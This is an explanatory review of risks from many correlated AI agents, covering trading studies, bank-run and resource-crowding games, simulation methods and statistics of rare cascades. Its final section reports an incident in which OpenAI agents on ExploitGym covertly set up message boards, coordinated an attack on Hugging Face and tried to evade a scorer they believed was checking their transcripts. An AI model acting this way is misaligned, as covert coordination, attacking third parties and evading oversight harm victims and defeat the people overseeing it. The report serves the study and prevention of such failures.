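Prices fall more abruptly when selling rules have a threshold. Suppose each instance sells $400,000 of shares once the price has fallen 10%. News that lowers the price by 9% triggers no sales, but news that lowers it by 10% triggers all of them, and the total fall reaches 20%. If the operator spreads the thresholds evenly between 5% and 25%, the total fall after the 10% shock is only 15%, but the 9% shock now leads to a total fall of 13% because some instances sell earlier. Varying the thresholds removes the jump, as in Kirman's example of consumers whose demand jumps at different prices, but it also causes more selling after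 smaller shocks.

Something similar has happened with much simpler software. Kohli recounts that when the US stock market crashed in October 1987, investors had $60–90 billion of shares under "portfolio insurance" formulas that triggered sales as prices fell.

### Language models trading one share

The fire-sale example fixes the selling rule in advance, whereas language models decide for themselves what to trade. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, measured how similar those decisions are by splitting each trade into two parts:

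trade = λ × (true value − price) + residual

The first part pushes the price towards the share's true value, and λ measures how strongly. The residual is everything else, such as a response to a recent trend. If the residuals are correlated across agents, averaging over more agents does not reduce the variance below a certain floor.

Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 trading scenarios that varied the gap between price and value, the trend, the volatility and analysts' views. They averaged five answers per scenario and measured the correlation between the residuals of each of the 21 pairs of models. Pairs that scored higher on general capability tests had more strongly correlated residuals. Whether the two models came from the same company made no significant difference. The variance floor was 0.010, about half a single model's variance (0.021).

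The result for capability comes from only seven models, and the 21 pairs aren't independent observations because each model appears in six of them. The result for companies is weaker. The paper's appendix lists eight models, two from each of four companies, so if the seven came from that list, only three pairs shared a company. Kim and colleagues did find a company effect in their much larger comparison of test answers. As Ross and colleagues acknowledge, correlated residuals aren't necessarily errors, since two models that respond sensibly to the same trend will also have them.

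To see how similar trades affect a market, the researchers simulated trading in one stock whose true value was $100, then $120, then $90. Language-model agents saw a noisy estimate of the value and traded alongside "noise traders", who bought and sold at random. Each market used only one model. As language models replaced noise traders, the price followed the true value more closely for all three models tested. The average error was about $1.33 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, which responded most strongly to the gap between price and value, and about $2.10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most cautious.

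Acting alike helped because the agents were right about which way the price should move. The comparison favored them, though, because the traders they replaced knew nothing about the share.

Ross and colleagues then gave every agent eight pieces of market commentary each round, all claiming that the displayed estimate was 25–30% too high. With only language models trading, the average error was now five to seven times that of a market of noise traders. Every order had moved the price towards the true value under neutral commentary, but under the false commentary only 68% of Gemini's orders did, along with 54% of Claude Haiku 4.5's and 42% of Sonnet's.

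The commentary also included an instruction to trade on the lower estimate. An agent that followed it would value a $120 share at $92–96, so it could make a large error without reasoning badly. The experiment therefore tests the effect of giving every agent the same bad instruction as much as it tests how models judge false news. It had only three runs per condition, compared with five for the accurate-information markets.

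The experiment also could not test whether a mixture of models would be safer, because each market contained only one. The price moved with the average order rather than the total, so adding agents did not add selling pressure as it does in the fire-sale example. Ross and colleagues leave the effect of population size to future work.

### Leaving a fund before the others do

Copies of one model with the same information don't always act together. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a working paper published by the European Central Bank, simulated a mutual fund with 50 investors, 30 of whom could withdraw their money early. An investor who withdraws receives 1. An investor who stays receives:

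(50 − 1.25 × W) / (50 − W) × 2θ

W is the number who withdraw, and θ is the strength of the economy on a scale from 0 to 1. Withdrawals hurt those who stay because the fund must sell assets worth 1.25 to pay out 1.

If θ is 0.6, staying pays 1.2 when nobody withdraws but only 0.79 when the other 29 all withdraw, so staying is better in the first case and withdrawing is better in the second. In theory, then, either everyone stays or everyone withdraws when θ is between 0.5 and about 0.77. Below that range everyone should withdraw, and above it everyone should stay.

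Anand and colleagues compared two kinds of AI investor. Q-learning agents began with no knowledge of the game and learned by trial and error over 500,000 rounds. Language-model agents, all running DeepSeek R1, read a description of the game and decided once.

The Q-learning agents switched together from leaving to staying as the economy improved. Acting in unison became harmful when the researchers added default risk, so that staying paid 2θ on average but sometimes paid nothing. The agents then all left even in a strong economy, where each would have earned more by staying.

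The paper attributes this to the "hot stove effect", in which a bad experience stops an agent from trying the same thing again. Suppose θ is 0.8 and an agent has correctly learned that staying is worth 1.6. Each new result moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards that result, so five defaults in a row lower the estimate to 0.94, less than the certain 1 from leaving. The chance of a default in all of any given five rounds is only about 1 in 3,000, but the agents play many rounds. An agent with a low estimate mostly leaves, so it seldom gets the evidence that would correct the estimate. Because a default affects everyone who stayed, many agents can come to undervalue staying at the same time.

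The language models reasoned from the expected payoff, and default risk did not mislead them. They also left when the economy was weak and stayed when it was strong. In the middle range, some left and others stayed. Their reasoning text showed that they had formed different beliefs about what the others would do, even though their prompts were identical and the researchers had set the sampling temperature to zero to make the answers consistent. A later article, *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), explains that the prompt gave the models no basis for choosing between equally plausible beliefs.

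A modeller could still forecast how many instances will leave, despite the claim that this behaviour is unpredictable. The modeller would first have to measure how often an instance leaves, because the theory alone can't supply that probability. If each of the 30 left independently with a probability of one half, an average of 15 would leave, with a standard deviation of about 2.7.

The disagreement largely disappeared when each instance received its own slightly inaccurate reading of θ. The instances then formed similar beliefs and withdrew below roughly the threshold theory predicts, about 0.57 for these payoffs. The experiment used only one language model, so instances of other models may not disagree in the same way.

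### Shared opinions and shared risk rules

A shared opinion pushes the whole market up or down when there is only one stock, but with many stocks it may only move money from one to another. Kohli simulated a market of 20 large US companies, using their actual returns from 1990 to 2022 as the starting point.

The agents in the simulation follow rules and don't use language models. Each manages a client's money and forms a view of which stocks will do well. Part of that view is common to all agents with the same AI provider. Each agent also runs a daily risk check, which may sell stocks of every kind when the market becomes volatile or the client's losses pass 15%. Kohli set the largest provider's share at 80.5% to match its share of chatbot use, and took the correlation between providers' views from Ross and colleagues.

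The main measure, called the "tail fall" here, is the five-day fall in the whole market that the agents cause or exceed 1% of the time. It was 0.62% when agents managed 1% of the market, 1.41% when they managed 5% and 2.16% when they managed 15%. It was 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as with an older kind of automated adviser that had the same views but reviewed each client once a month, on staggered dates, though this ratio is uncertain (1.82 ± 0.79 at a 5% share).

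Provider concentration did not increase the tail fall. The agents' views were so similar that they were equivalent to those of about two independent investors, yet using a single provider caused no more market-wide selling than using many. An agent that prefers one share usually sells another to buy it, so agents cause little net selling even when their views are unanimous. The risk checks, by contrast, can make every agent sell everything at the same time.

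This finding depends on which decisions the views affect. If the provider's model also decided how much of a client's money to keep in shares, a shared opinion could move the whole market. For example, in Kohli's test of false information, a pessimistic error lasting five days lowered the market by 1.05% when it affected the provider with 80% of clients, by 0.67% when it affected a provider with 40%, and by 0.19% when it affected one of ten equal providers. When the error reached every provider, the market fell by about 1.2–1.3% however the clients were divided.

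The type of market decline also matters. Kohli replayed past crises with agents managing 10% of the market. The agents deepened the 2020 crash, a 39.7% fall, by another 8.6 percentage points, but they reduced the 2008 decline by 1.5 points because they sold early and began buying again before the market reached the bottom.

### A fragility index and its limits

Regulators can't see every agent's rules, so Kohli proposes an index based on public prices and the agents' combined trading:

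index = price impact × volatility × √(variation in agents' daily net trading) / (1 − κ)

The square root comes from the full simulation's assumption that four times as much selling lowers the price only twice as far. Under this assumption, κ shrinks as selling grows, which limits the cascade. The explosive growth in the fire-sale example requires the price to fall in direct proportion to selling.

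Kohli tested the index on 240 simulated economies with random settings, using the first half of each to forecast the tail fall in the second half. In economies held back for testing, the index explained 56% of the variation. The agents' share of the market explained 23%, and provider concentration explained none. Leaving out κ did not change the 56%, so the test provides no evidence that measuring the feedback improves the forecast. All 240 economies came from the simulator that inspired the index, so it is unknown how well the index would work in a real market.

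Kohli also tried several ways of reducing the tail fall:

| Change | Effect on the tail fall |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | 0% ± 5 |
| More personalised views | +6% ± 3 |
| Strong random noise in each agent's views | +12% ± 4 |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% ± 6 |
| A daily trading cap once agents' total trading passes a limit | −35% ± 4 |
| Different risk-rule settings for each agent | −52% ± 6 |
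| The last three together | −63% ± 4 |

Adding noise to the views backfired because it made agents trade far more, which also cost their clients money. The three changes that worked altered the risk rules or the timing of trades.

The best remedy depended on the selling rule. Giving agents different settings reduced the tail fall by 65% when they all sold in response to volatility, but by only 8% ± 12 when they all sold in response to losses. Under the loss rule, clients' losses already reached the threshold at different times because they held different proportions of shares. Spreading trades over several days worked better under this rule, reducing the tail fall by 34%. A simplified version of the theory had suggested the opposite pairing of remedies and rules, so a remedy that works in one model of a market may be a poor choice in another.

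The combined remedy reduced the tail fall by 59–70% under 14 alternative assumptions, with no clear effect on clients' returns. But no version included investors who anticipate the agents' trades. Such investors might soften the fall by buying when the agents sell, or worsen it by selling just before them.

### Crowding a limited resource

Agents that share a limited resource can waste it by all making the same good choice. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), language models submitted jobs to two simulated servers. Server A could process six jobs per round, and server B could process two.

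In one test, sixteen instances of GPT-6 Luna saw how many requests each server had received and rejected in the previous round. All sixteen chose A. The ten whose jobs A rejected all switched to B, and the eight still waiting then all went back to A. The same sequence occurred in all 12 groups. Groups that didn't see the counts finished sooner, because most of their rejected agents tried A again.

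*Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (2026) describes the same problem in the minority game, where players win by choosing the less popular of two options. If all players predict the crowd the same way, they fall into cycles or leave capacity unused.

The counts also helped when server A had recovered from a failure but the status report still listed it as down, because they could show that someone's job had succeeded there. They lowered the share of missed deadlines from 74% to 20% for Haiku 5.5, the successor to Claude Haiku 4.5.

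In a later experiment, nine agents had one round left and a shared record showed that A was working again. Almost every instance of four models chose A, so A completed six jobs and B completed none. An agent that switched to B would have raised its chance of success from 67% to 100%, but no agent could see the others' choices. Instances of a fifth model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, favoured B and completed 4.88 jobs on average. A planner could have completed eight jobs, and nine agents that independently chose A 74% of the time would have averaged 7.4.

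Ezaki and colleagues then added a random number to each prompt without saying what it was for. Some groups of nine all received the same number, and in other groups every agent received a different one. Across all groups, the two conditions used exactly the same prompts:

| Numbers within a group | GPT-6.1 Sol: chose A | GPT-6.1 Sol: jobs completed | Gemini: chose A | Gemini: jobs completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
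| Same for everyone | 74% | 5.12 | 66% | 5.50 |
| Different for everyone | 73% | 7.25 | 67% | 7.25 |

A representative agent that chooses A about 74% of the time predicts roughly 7.4 jobs for Sol in both rows. This prediction is close when the instances' numbers differ and far too high when they are the same. Sol tended to choose B only when its number was high, so when a group shared a number, either the whole group chose A or most of it chose B. The average choice doesn't show this pattern, because the pattern depends on which instances received the same prompt.

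Giving agents different numbers helps only if the model responds to them. Haiku 5.5 chose A whatever its number was. An explicit rule that sent agents with numbers below 0.22 to B and all others to A raised completions to 7.46 for both Sol and Haiku. Under a looser rule that let agents with higher numbers choose freely, too many of them also chose B, which reduced Luna's completions from 6.25 to 5.25.

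Crowding wastes capacity only when demand exceeds what the popular option can handle before the deadline. A could process all the jobs by itself if there were six jobs and one round, or nine jobs and two rounds.

Small changes in wording can also determine whether agents act together. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), a shared warning about other drivers led agents to keep crowding one of two roads. *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) studied agents that moved around a circle after reading where the others were. GPT agents synchronized when they read numerical summaries but not when they read histograms, while Claude agents did the reverse when the interaction was strong.

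### When diversity reduces overload

Mixing models can prevent crowding, but only if each group of agents that choose alike is small enough for the resource to hold. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, studied seven agents that repeatedly decided whether to use a resource with room for one to six of them. The agents ran on small, old language models, such as GPT-2, and some versions also learned from their results.

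With little capacity, mixed models that learned overloaded the resource more often than agents that flipped independent coins. With plenty of capacity, the mixed models almost never overloaded it, while the coin-flipping agents still did. The ranking reversed when there was room for about half the agents.

Johnson explains this by the sizes of the groups. In the version where agents could form groups, they usually split into two opposing groups of three and one loner. If the two groups took exact turns, three or four agents would try to use the resource every round, which would always overload a capacity of two and never overload a capacity of five. If the seven agents instead each flipped a coin weighted to match the capacity, they would overload the resource 32% of the time at a capacity of two and 36% at a capacity of five.

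Johnson labels the coin-flippers "identical" models, but they are independent by construction and already have the right probability of trying. Identical models that learned did worst when capacity was scarce. The experiment therefore shows that a mixture can do worse than well-calibrated chance, but not that it does worse than copies of one model. Johnson recommends identical cheap software for seven electric cars that share two chargers, which would work if the cars randomised independently, but the identical agents in the server experiment mostly did not.

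The overload may not show up at all in individual agents' scores. When the resource had room for only one agent, it was overloaded in 91.5% of rounds, yet some of Johnson's agents won 84% of theirs because the game also rewarded agents for staying away from an overloaded resource.

Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, used commercial language models in a similar game with three or four players. Larger models overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds and smaller ones in 53.8%, both well above the 26–31% for coin flips. The 43 runs also differed in other ways, including the personalities that the prompts assigned, so model size may not explain the difference between larger and smaller models.

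### What the agents have in common

These results seem to disagree about whether similar agents are dangerous, but the agents shared different things:

| Experiment | What the agents shared | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues, accurate estimate | Model and roughly correct information | The price followed the true value |
| Ross and colleagues, false commentary | Model and a misleading instruction | The price moved away from the true value |
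| Anand and colleagues, Q-learning | Learning rule and experience of defaults | Everyone withdrew |
| Anand and colleagues, language models | Model and prompt, but not beliefs about the others | Some withdrew |
| Kohli | Market data, risk rules and timing | The whole market fell |
| Ezaki and colleagues, same number | Model and the entire prompt | Agents crowded one server |
| Ezaki and colleagues, different numbers | Model and most of the prompt | Two of the models spread out |

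The outcome in each of these studies depended less on whether the agents shared a model than on whether something led them to take the same action at the same time, and whether that action was a good one for all of them to take. Agents with the same model split in the fund experiment and crowded together in the server experiment, while Kohli's agents sold together without a language model.

The evidence on providers also conflicts less than it seems to. A second provider limits an error that begins inside the first, as in Kohli's test of false information, but it does nothing about a risk rule or a piece of commentary that reaches the customers of both. Ross and colleagues found that capable models from different companies trade alike, which is a separate reason to expect limited protection, though the finding rests on few models.

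Private, noisy readings of the economy made the fund's investors behave more alike, because each reading was evidence about the same thing, whereas private random numbers made the server agents behave differently from one another. Random numbers would be the wrong remedy for the fund. If θ were 0.6 and the numbers led half of the 30 investors to leave, they would receive 1 and the rest about 1.07, although all 30 would have received 1.2 if everyone had stayed.

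## Simulating a deployment of many agents

In a real deployment, instances may read the same inputs, copy one another, pass on errors and compete for a resource at once. Formulas that each cover one mechanism can't show how these effects combine, so developers also run simulations. Calling the real model for every agent is slow and expensive, but every cheaper design leaves something out, and the missing part may be what causes the failure.

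### Five designs

| Design | What it keeps | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| A model call for every agent | Each agent's own context, and the errors the model makes on it | Large populations and many repeats, because of the cost |
| Model calls for each type of agent | Differences between types, at full population size | Differences and shared influences within a type |
| A model coupled to a summary of the population | Feedback between individuals and the crowd | Who influences whom |
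| Strategies that a model writes and a computer runs | The model's plan, including its planned reactions | Reactions to new text or to situations the plan doesn't cover |
| Fitted surrogates | The measured response to a few chosen inputs | Everything else the agent would have read |

If each agent's decision takes a separate call, a thousand agents that each decide 100 times need 100,000 calls, and repeating the run 100 times takes ten million. The design therefore suits small populations, or agents that decide only once or twice, like those in the song experiment.

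AgentTorch, a framework for simulating large populations, can save calls by grouping similar agents. Chopra, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *On the limits of agency in agent-based models*, used it to simulate 8.4 million residents of New York City during the Covid-19 pandemic:

1. They sorted residents into types by characteristics such as age, gender and income.
2. They asked GPT-3.5 three times whether a person of each type would go to work that week, and took the share of "yes" answers as a probability.
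3. They made a separate random draw from that probability for each resident.

About 400 calls covered one weekly decision for the whole city. The separate draws are reasonable if all agents of a type would get the same prompt, since Fortuna and Bertalanič found that repeated answers to one question vary almost independently. But separate draws leave out any shared influence that isn't in the prompt, such as a document that only some agents have read.

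Three answers per type are also too few to detect a rare failure. If an agent fails 1% of the time, there is a 97% chance that none of the three answers will contain the failure, and the simulation will assign the failure zero probability for every agent of that type. In the other 3% of cases, it will assign a probability of at least one third.

Chopra and colleagues compared this design with 300 agents that each had their own model call. The mean squared error for unemployment forecasts was 24.6 with types and 57.0 with individual calls. For infections, it was 95 and 4,312. The comparison mainly shows how much shrinking the population reduces accuracy, not that types are better than individuals. Both designs were limited to 300 calls per step, so the individual version simulated only 300 people and scaled up the result. Hand-written rules for all 8.4 million residents also beat the individual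 version.

*MF-LLM* (Mi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) simulates a population using a mean field made of text. One language model writes a short summary of what the population has been doing. Another reads that summary along with an agent's profile and writes the agent's response. The first model then updates the summary, and the cycle repeats. Agents who act in the same step respond independently, given their profiles and the summary.

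Mi and colleagues tested this on recorded reactions to events on the Chinese social network Weibo. The relative entropy between the simulated and real responses was 47% lower than when agents saw only their profile and the topic. Without training on Weibo data, the reduction was 33%. A model trained on individual responses, with no summary, predicted single responses best, but its relative entropy was 56% higher than the full method's. As in Itkin's recorded societies, predicting individuals well did not guarantee a good forecast of the group.

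Because every agent reads the same summary, a rumour can't spread through one circle of friends and miss another. A mistake in the summary also reaches them all at once, so the simulator can introduce a common cause that the real population doesn't have.

Willis and Leibo reduced the number of model calls by asking a model to describe a strategy once and then translate it into a computer program. Hundreds of these programs can play against one another with no further calls, and a developer can read them before deployment.

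Fitted surrogates take even less compute. Their accuracy depends mostly on what information the agents have, but also on whether the modeller chooses the right inputs. In Itkin's version of EconAgent, a rule with four inputs needed only one or two thousand decisions to reproduce the Phillips correlation within the chosen tolerance. Rules with fewer inputs never did, however many decisions Itkin collected.

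### Group size in three games

Willis and Leibo had in mind a service with limited capacity that many AI assistants share. Each assistant can use it heavily for its own user or hold back, and if too many use it heavily, it slows down for everyone. They studied this kind of conflict in three games of twenty rounds:

| Game | Choice in each round | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | Contribute 1 or keep it | Contributions double, and everyone gets an equal share |
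| Collective risk | Contribute 1 or keep it | Everyone receives 2 if at least half contribute |
| Common pool | Harvest lightly or heavily | The stock lasts if everyone harvests lightly, and disappears for good if everyone harvests heavily in any round |

Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote 1,024 strategies per game, in the form of programs. Half the prompts described a collective attitude, using words such as "altruistic", and half a selfish one, using words such as "opportunistic". The programs had access to how many other players had cooperated in earlier rounds, but not which ones, and they could not communicate.

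The researchers formed groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256 from each model's strategies and drew every mixture of attitudes 200 times. They scored welfare from 0% for the lowest possible total payoff to 100% for the highest. Gemini's strategies did well in the common-pool game in groups of four, whatever the mixture. In groups of 64, they reached only about 50% welfare even when every strategy was collective, which a developer who had tested only small groups would have missed.

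Willis and Leibo then let 512 simulated users change their assistants. In each generation, users played four games and compared their payoff with that of one other user chosen at random. If payoffs run from 0 to 1, the chance of copying the other user's model and attitude was:

chance of copying = 1 / (1 + e^(−(other user's payoff − own payoff)))

This is 50% when the payoffs are equal and at most 73%, so success has only a moderate influence on each choice. The pressure adds up over 2,000 generations, however. These are the averages of 100 runs at the end:

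| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Common pool | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

Willis and Leibo attribute the better results in small groups to the chance that every member of a group is collective. Such a group does well, so other users copy its members. If half the users are collective, about one in sixteen groups of four is entirely collective, but a group of 64 almost never is. The payoffs in the public goods game also favour selfishness more as groups grow. A player who contributes 1 gets back 0.50 in a group of four but only 0.03 in a group of 64.

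The result held when users played sixteen games per generation instead of four. Changing how strongly payoffs influenced copying altered the numbers, but larger groups still carried the greater risk. Willis and Leibo present the results as a sign of possible risks, not a forecast, because real users have reasons other than payoff for keeping an assistant and real assistants have more than two options. The simulation draws each assistant's strategy separately from a pool of hundreds, so it leaves out the case in which a provider gives all its customers the same program.

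### Why the mean is not enough

The collective-risk game is another case in which an average hides the outcomes behind it. In a group of four, a round can have only five scores:

| Contributors | Welfare in that round |
|---|---|
| 0 | 14% |
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 100% |
| 3 | 86% |
| 4 | 71% |

The imitation runs averaged 57%, a score no single round can produce. That average combines rounds in which the group averted the disaster with rounds in which it didn't. The 23% average for groups of 64 is easier to explain, since a group in which nobody contributes scores 24%.

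A simulation report should include the spread of outcomes across runs and the share of runs that exceed what the operator can handle, as well as the mean. It should also give the number of runs, because with only 100, an estimate of the worst 1% of outcomes depends on a single run.

### Choices that can hide a failure

The developer chooses how much input the simulated agents share, and this choice can create or remove a correlated failure. In Itkin's tests of EconAgent's consumption decision, for example, misreadings averaged out when they were private but not when communities shared them. The developer can estimate how much input to share from logs of how often two instances read the same page or message. Without such logs, the developer can at least get a range of results by running the simulation with fully private inputs and then with fully shared ones.

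The simulated agents should also use the same models as the deployment, in the same proportions. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a Gradient Institute report, that rewording an agent's prompt or adding a tool in effect creates a different agent. They suggest rewording prompts without changing their meaning to see whether the group's behaviour changes. To check for shared weaknesses, they suggest giving every agent the same unfamiliar cases and measuring how similar their answers are. Testers should compare the wrong answers, as Kim and colleagues did.

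A realistic network must reproduce who is connected to whom, as well as the number of contacts. Itkin found that AgentTorch's shortcut works for people's decisions to isolate but not for the spread of infection, which depends on who meets whom. A version in which anyone could infect anyone overestimated the peak of the epidemic, mainly because it left out clustering. In a clustered network, a person's contacts are often one another's contacts too, so infected people often meet others who already have the disease. Baumann and Starnini's networks had little clustering, and differences in the number of contacts caused the error instead.

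The timing of agents' updates can matter as much as the network. Many simulators update agents in batches to save time, and agents in the same batch can't react to one another. In the investment example, hiding the first eleven agents' choices from one another made wrong cascades much rarer. A simulator that updates eleven agents at a time could accidentally have a similar effect.

The order in which messages arrive also affects the outcome. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which AI assistants search for businesses, negotiate with the businesses' own agents and pay for orders. Every model tested strongly favoured the first proposal it received, which made a fast response 10 to 30 times as valuable as a good offer. A simulator that presented all the offers together would remove the advantage of speed. If many assistants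 had this bias in a real market, they could all send their customers to the same fast seller. The assistants came close to the best possible outcome only with ideal search, and their results got sharply worse as the market grew.

Some failures occur only after an outside event triggers them. One of the Weibo events was a rumour about the athlete Liu Xiang, in which a burst of reposts without comment misled many people. Mi and colleagues had to insert such bursts into the simulation by hand to reproduce the turning points in the real data, because their method can't detect outside events. Reid and colleagues recommend adding tool failures, lost messages and a malfunctioning agent.

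They also recommend increasing the number of agents to look for tipping points, and repeating each run from the same starting conditions because chance affects the outcome, as it did in the parallel worlds of the song experiment.

### What a hundred quiet runs can rule out

Suppose a developer runs a simulation 100 times and never sees a cascade. If each run has a probability p of a cascade, the probability of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that the runs leave open at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

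p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs without a cascade | Highest rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If each run represents one day, a rate of 3% would mean about eleven cascades a year. Adding agents to each run doesn't lower the limit, because each run still counts as only one observation of whether a cascade occurred.

The runs must also be independent with respect to whatever causes a cascade. Suppose the developer uses ten sets of documents and repeats each one ten times. If a cascade depends only on the documents, the 100 runs give ten independent chances to see one, and the cascade rate could still be as high as 26%.

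Ordinary runs are therefore an inefficient way to study rare failures. Reid and colleagues consider it better to provoke them, and the results can still give a rate:

rate of cascades from a cause = how often the cause occurs × chance of a cascade when it does

Suppose logs show that instances retrieve a corrupted document on one occasion in 200. The developer inserts such a document in 100 runs and sees 30 cascades. The estimated rate of cascades from this cause is 0.005 × 0.30, or 0.15% per occasion. In 100 ordinary runs, the developer would have an 86% chance of seeing none. This method covers only causes that somebody has thought of, and it needs a reliable estimate of how often each one occurs.

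### Too much correlation, or too little

A simulation in which one model plays every role can make a population look more uniform than it is. Mi and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini and a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model gave very similar responses for different simulated people. Before training on Weibo data, their responses diverged more from the real ones than those of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model did (relative entropies of 1.65 and 1.28, compared with 0.65). The researchers suggest that larger models respond less to small differences between prompts, although these models also differ in ways other than size.

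Whether such uniformity is a flaw depends on what the simulated agents represent. If a thousand real instances will run on one model, their similarity belongs in the simulation, but the same model shouldn't also play customers, suppliers or another company's agents. Shared assumptions may then hide failures. A simulated customer might write an ambiguous request that a support agent on the same model understands, while a real customer's request would confuse it.

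Simplifying the environment can hide failures that arise when instances affect one another. If a test gives each instance its own copy of a service, instances can't slow one another down, even if the real service has a limit that they all share. In Itkin's test of TwinMarket, the weakness was in how strongly prices reacted to trades. Reid and colleagues list other common simplifications, including short runs, few available actions and neatly structured inputs. Before trusting a simulation that shows no failures, a developer can list everything that two instances could both affect, such as files, queues, budgets and prices, and check that the simulation includes it.

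Reid and colleagues suggest using a safety factor to allow for such gaps. If 1% of simulated runs fail and the factor is 5, the operator plans for a 5% failure rate. The factor should be larger for a complex environment than for a simple, well-tested one. But multiplying an observed rate of zero gives zero, so after 100 runs without a failure it makes more sense to multiply the 3% upper limit. A safety factor also doesn't show how many instances would fail together through a link that the simulation omits.

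### Checking a simulation against a limited deployment

Reid and colleagues divide testing into four stages that gradually increase the possible harm:

1. Simulations of simplified situations give early evidence of how the agents interact.
2. Sandboxed tests add realistic conditions but keep the agents isolated from the outside world.
3. A pilot lets a limited number of agents do real work, with extra safeguards and human oversight.
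4. Full deployment continues with monitoring for both known and unexpected failures.

If the results of one stage disagree with those of the previous stage, they advise finding out why before going further. They also warn that the extra oversight in a pilot can hide coordination problems that will appear once people supervise the agents less closely.

A pilot can also be too small to show a feedback loop. In the fire-sale example, a thousand instances doubled the initial fall in the price, but a pilot with 50 instances would have increased the fall by less than 3%. A short pilot also can't show that cascades are rare, because 60 days without one are still consistent with a rate of almost 5% a day.

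A pilot is more useful for checking the parts of the simulation that produce a cascade. The developer should first simulate the pilot, with the same number of instances and the same kinds of input, and record the predictions before the pilot starts. The predictions should include how often failures coincide and how instances respond to one another, as well as the average failure rate.

Suppose the pilot has 50 instances that each fail 1% of the time. The average is 0.5 failures per occasion, whether or not the failures are correlated. If the instances fail independently, the standard deviation is 0.70, but with the correlation of 0.046 from the one-factor example, it is about 1.27. A simulation that matched the average but predicted a standard deviation of 0.70 would have missed the correlation. The difference between the two standard deviations looks small in the pilot but would be far larger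 with a thousand instances.

Adjusting a simulation to fit the pilot makes it harder to tell whether the simulation includes the right links. Chopra and colleagues tuned three parameters to past infections and unemployment, then tested the model on later data. This is a better test than the original fit, but a tuned parameter can still compensate for a missing link as long as conditions stay the same. A harder test is to change something in the pilot, such as doubling the number of instances that share a memory, and see whether the simulation predicts the effect without further tuning.

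## Incidents and detection in running systems

A running deployment can fail in ways that no simulation included. The operator then has to work out from the logs whether the instances failed for a shared reason, affected one another, or both. In the best-documented case so far, the agents were not supposed to be in contact with each other.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of cybersecurity tasks called ExploitGym. Each agent was meant to work alone, but many found a way to exchange messages. Some used it to organise an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model running with reduced safeguards.

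OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research to investigate. Over six days at OpenAI, they counted about 1,200 agents on the main message board and more than 70,000 messages and files (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 700 of those agents took part in the attack, and roughly 95% of the attackers ran on the research model.

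Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on the board. The attack began on July 11, when one agent announced that it had found a way into Hugging Face's systems and another reproduced the result. The share of agents on the board that took part then rose from about 20% to over 90%.

That 90% refers to 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack started. Among everyone who ever used the board, participation was about 58%, because that group includes agents that were not active during the attack.

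A few agents had far more influence than the rest. One agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. The investigators sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to it. A model built around the average participant would leave this agent out.

### Shared causes and spread

Contagion is the obvious explanation for the jump in participation, and the records show agents reading about the discovery on the board, mentioning it in their reasoning and then joining in. But the agents also had a lot in common before they read about it.

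Most of the agents ran on the same model. Many had tasks that nobody could complete as instructed, a flaw that ExploitGym's developers estimate affects 30–40% of its targets. After reading the paper that describes ExploitGym, the agents also shared the false belief that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify improper solutions. OpenAI ran no such check, but the group spent much of its effort trying to evade it. Newcomers to the board picked up the belief both from the paper and from other agents.

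Wijk and colleagues used AI tools to classify the stated motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The tools labeled 97 as wanting information about the scorer, 25 as acting on an assignment from another agent, and 21 as wanting to help their peers. The investigators did not check these labels closely. If the labels are roughly right, the board mainly spread news of an opportunity to agents that already had a reason to take it.

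The agents' habit of communicating seems to have come from a shared cause in the model or the tasks. On July 6, OpenAI replaced the service that earlier agents had used to exchange messages, and it says it erased everything on the old one. Agents launched from July 7 onwards could not have read the old messages, yet some were communicating by the following afternoon. OpenAI has also said that agents used similar boards during training from May, but the investigation did not cover the origin of the behaviour.

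The two mechanisms are easier to tell apart in the history of one small convention. On July 9, an agent created a personal mailbox on the board, and nobody wrote to it. About five hours later, a different agent had the same idea, apparently without having seen the first. About eight hours after that, an agent inspected a mailbox that another had just made and copied the pattern.

The agents could not always tell correlated behavior from a cascade. The agent that started the main board concluded that many others had discovered messaging at the same time, when they were responding to its example.

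### What the investigation left open

At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that the analysis identified as the main coordinators of the attack. They came from batches with different start times, and the investigators found no sign that they had expected to run out of budget together. Wijk and colleagues think an external process probably ended them but don't know what it was. Activity fell sharply afterwards, and someone who saw only the activity counts might think the agents had quit one after another.

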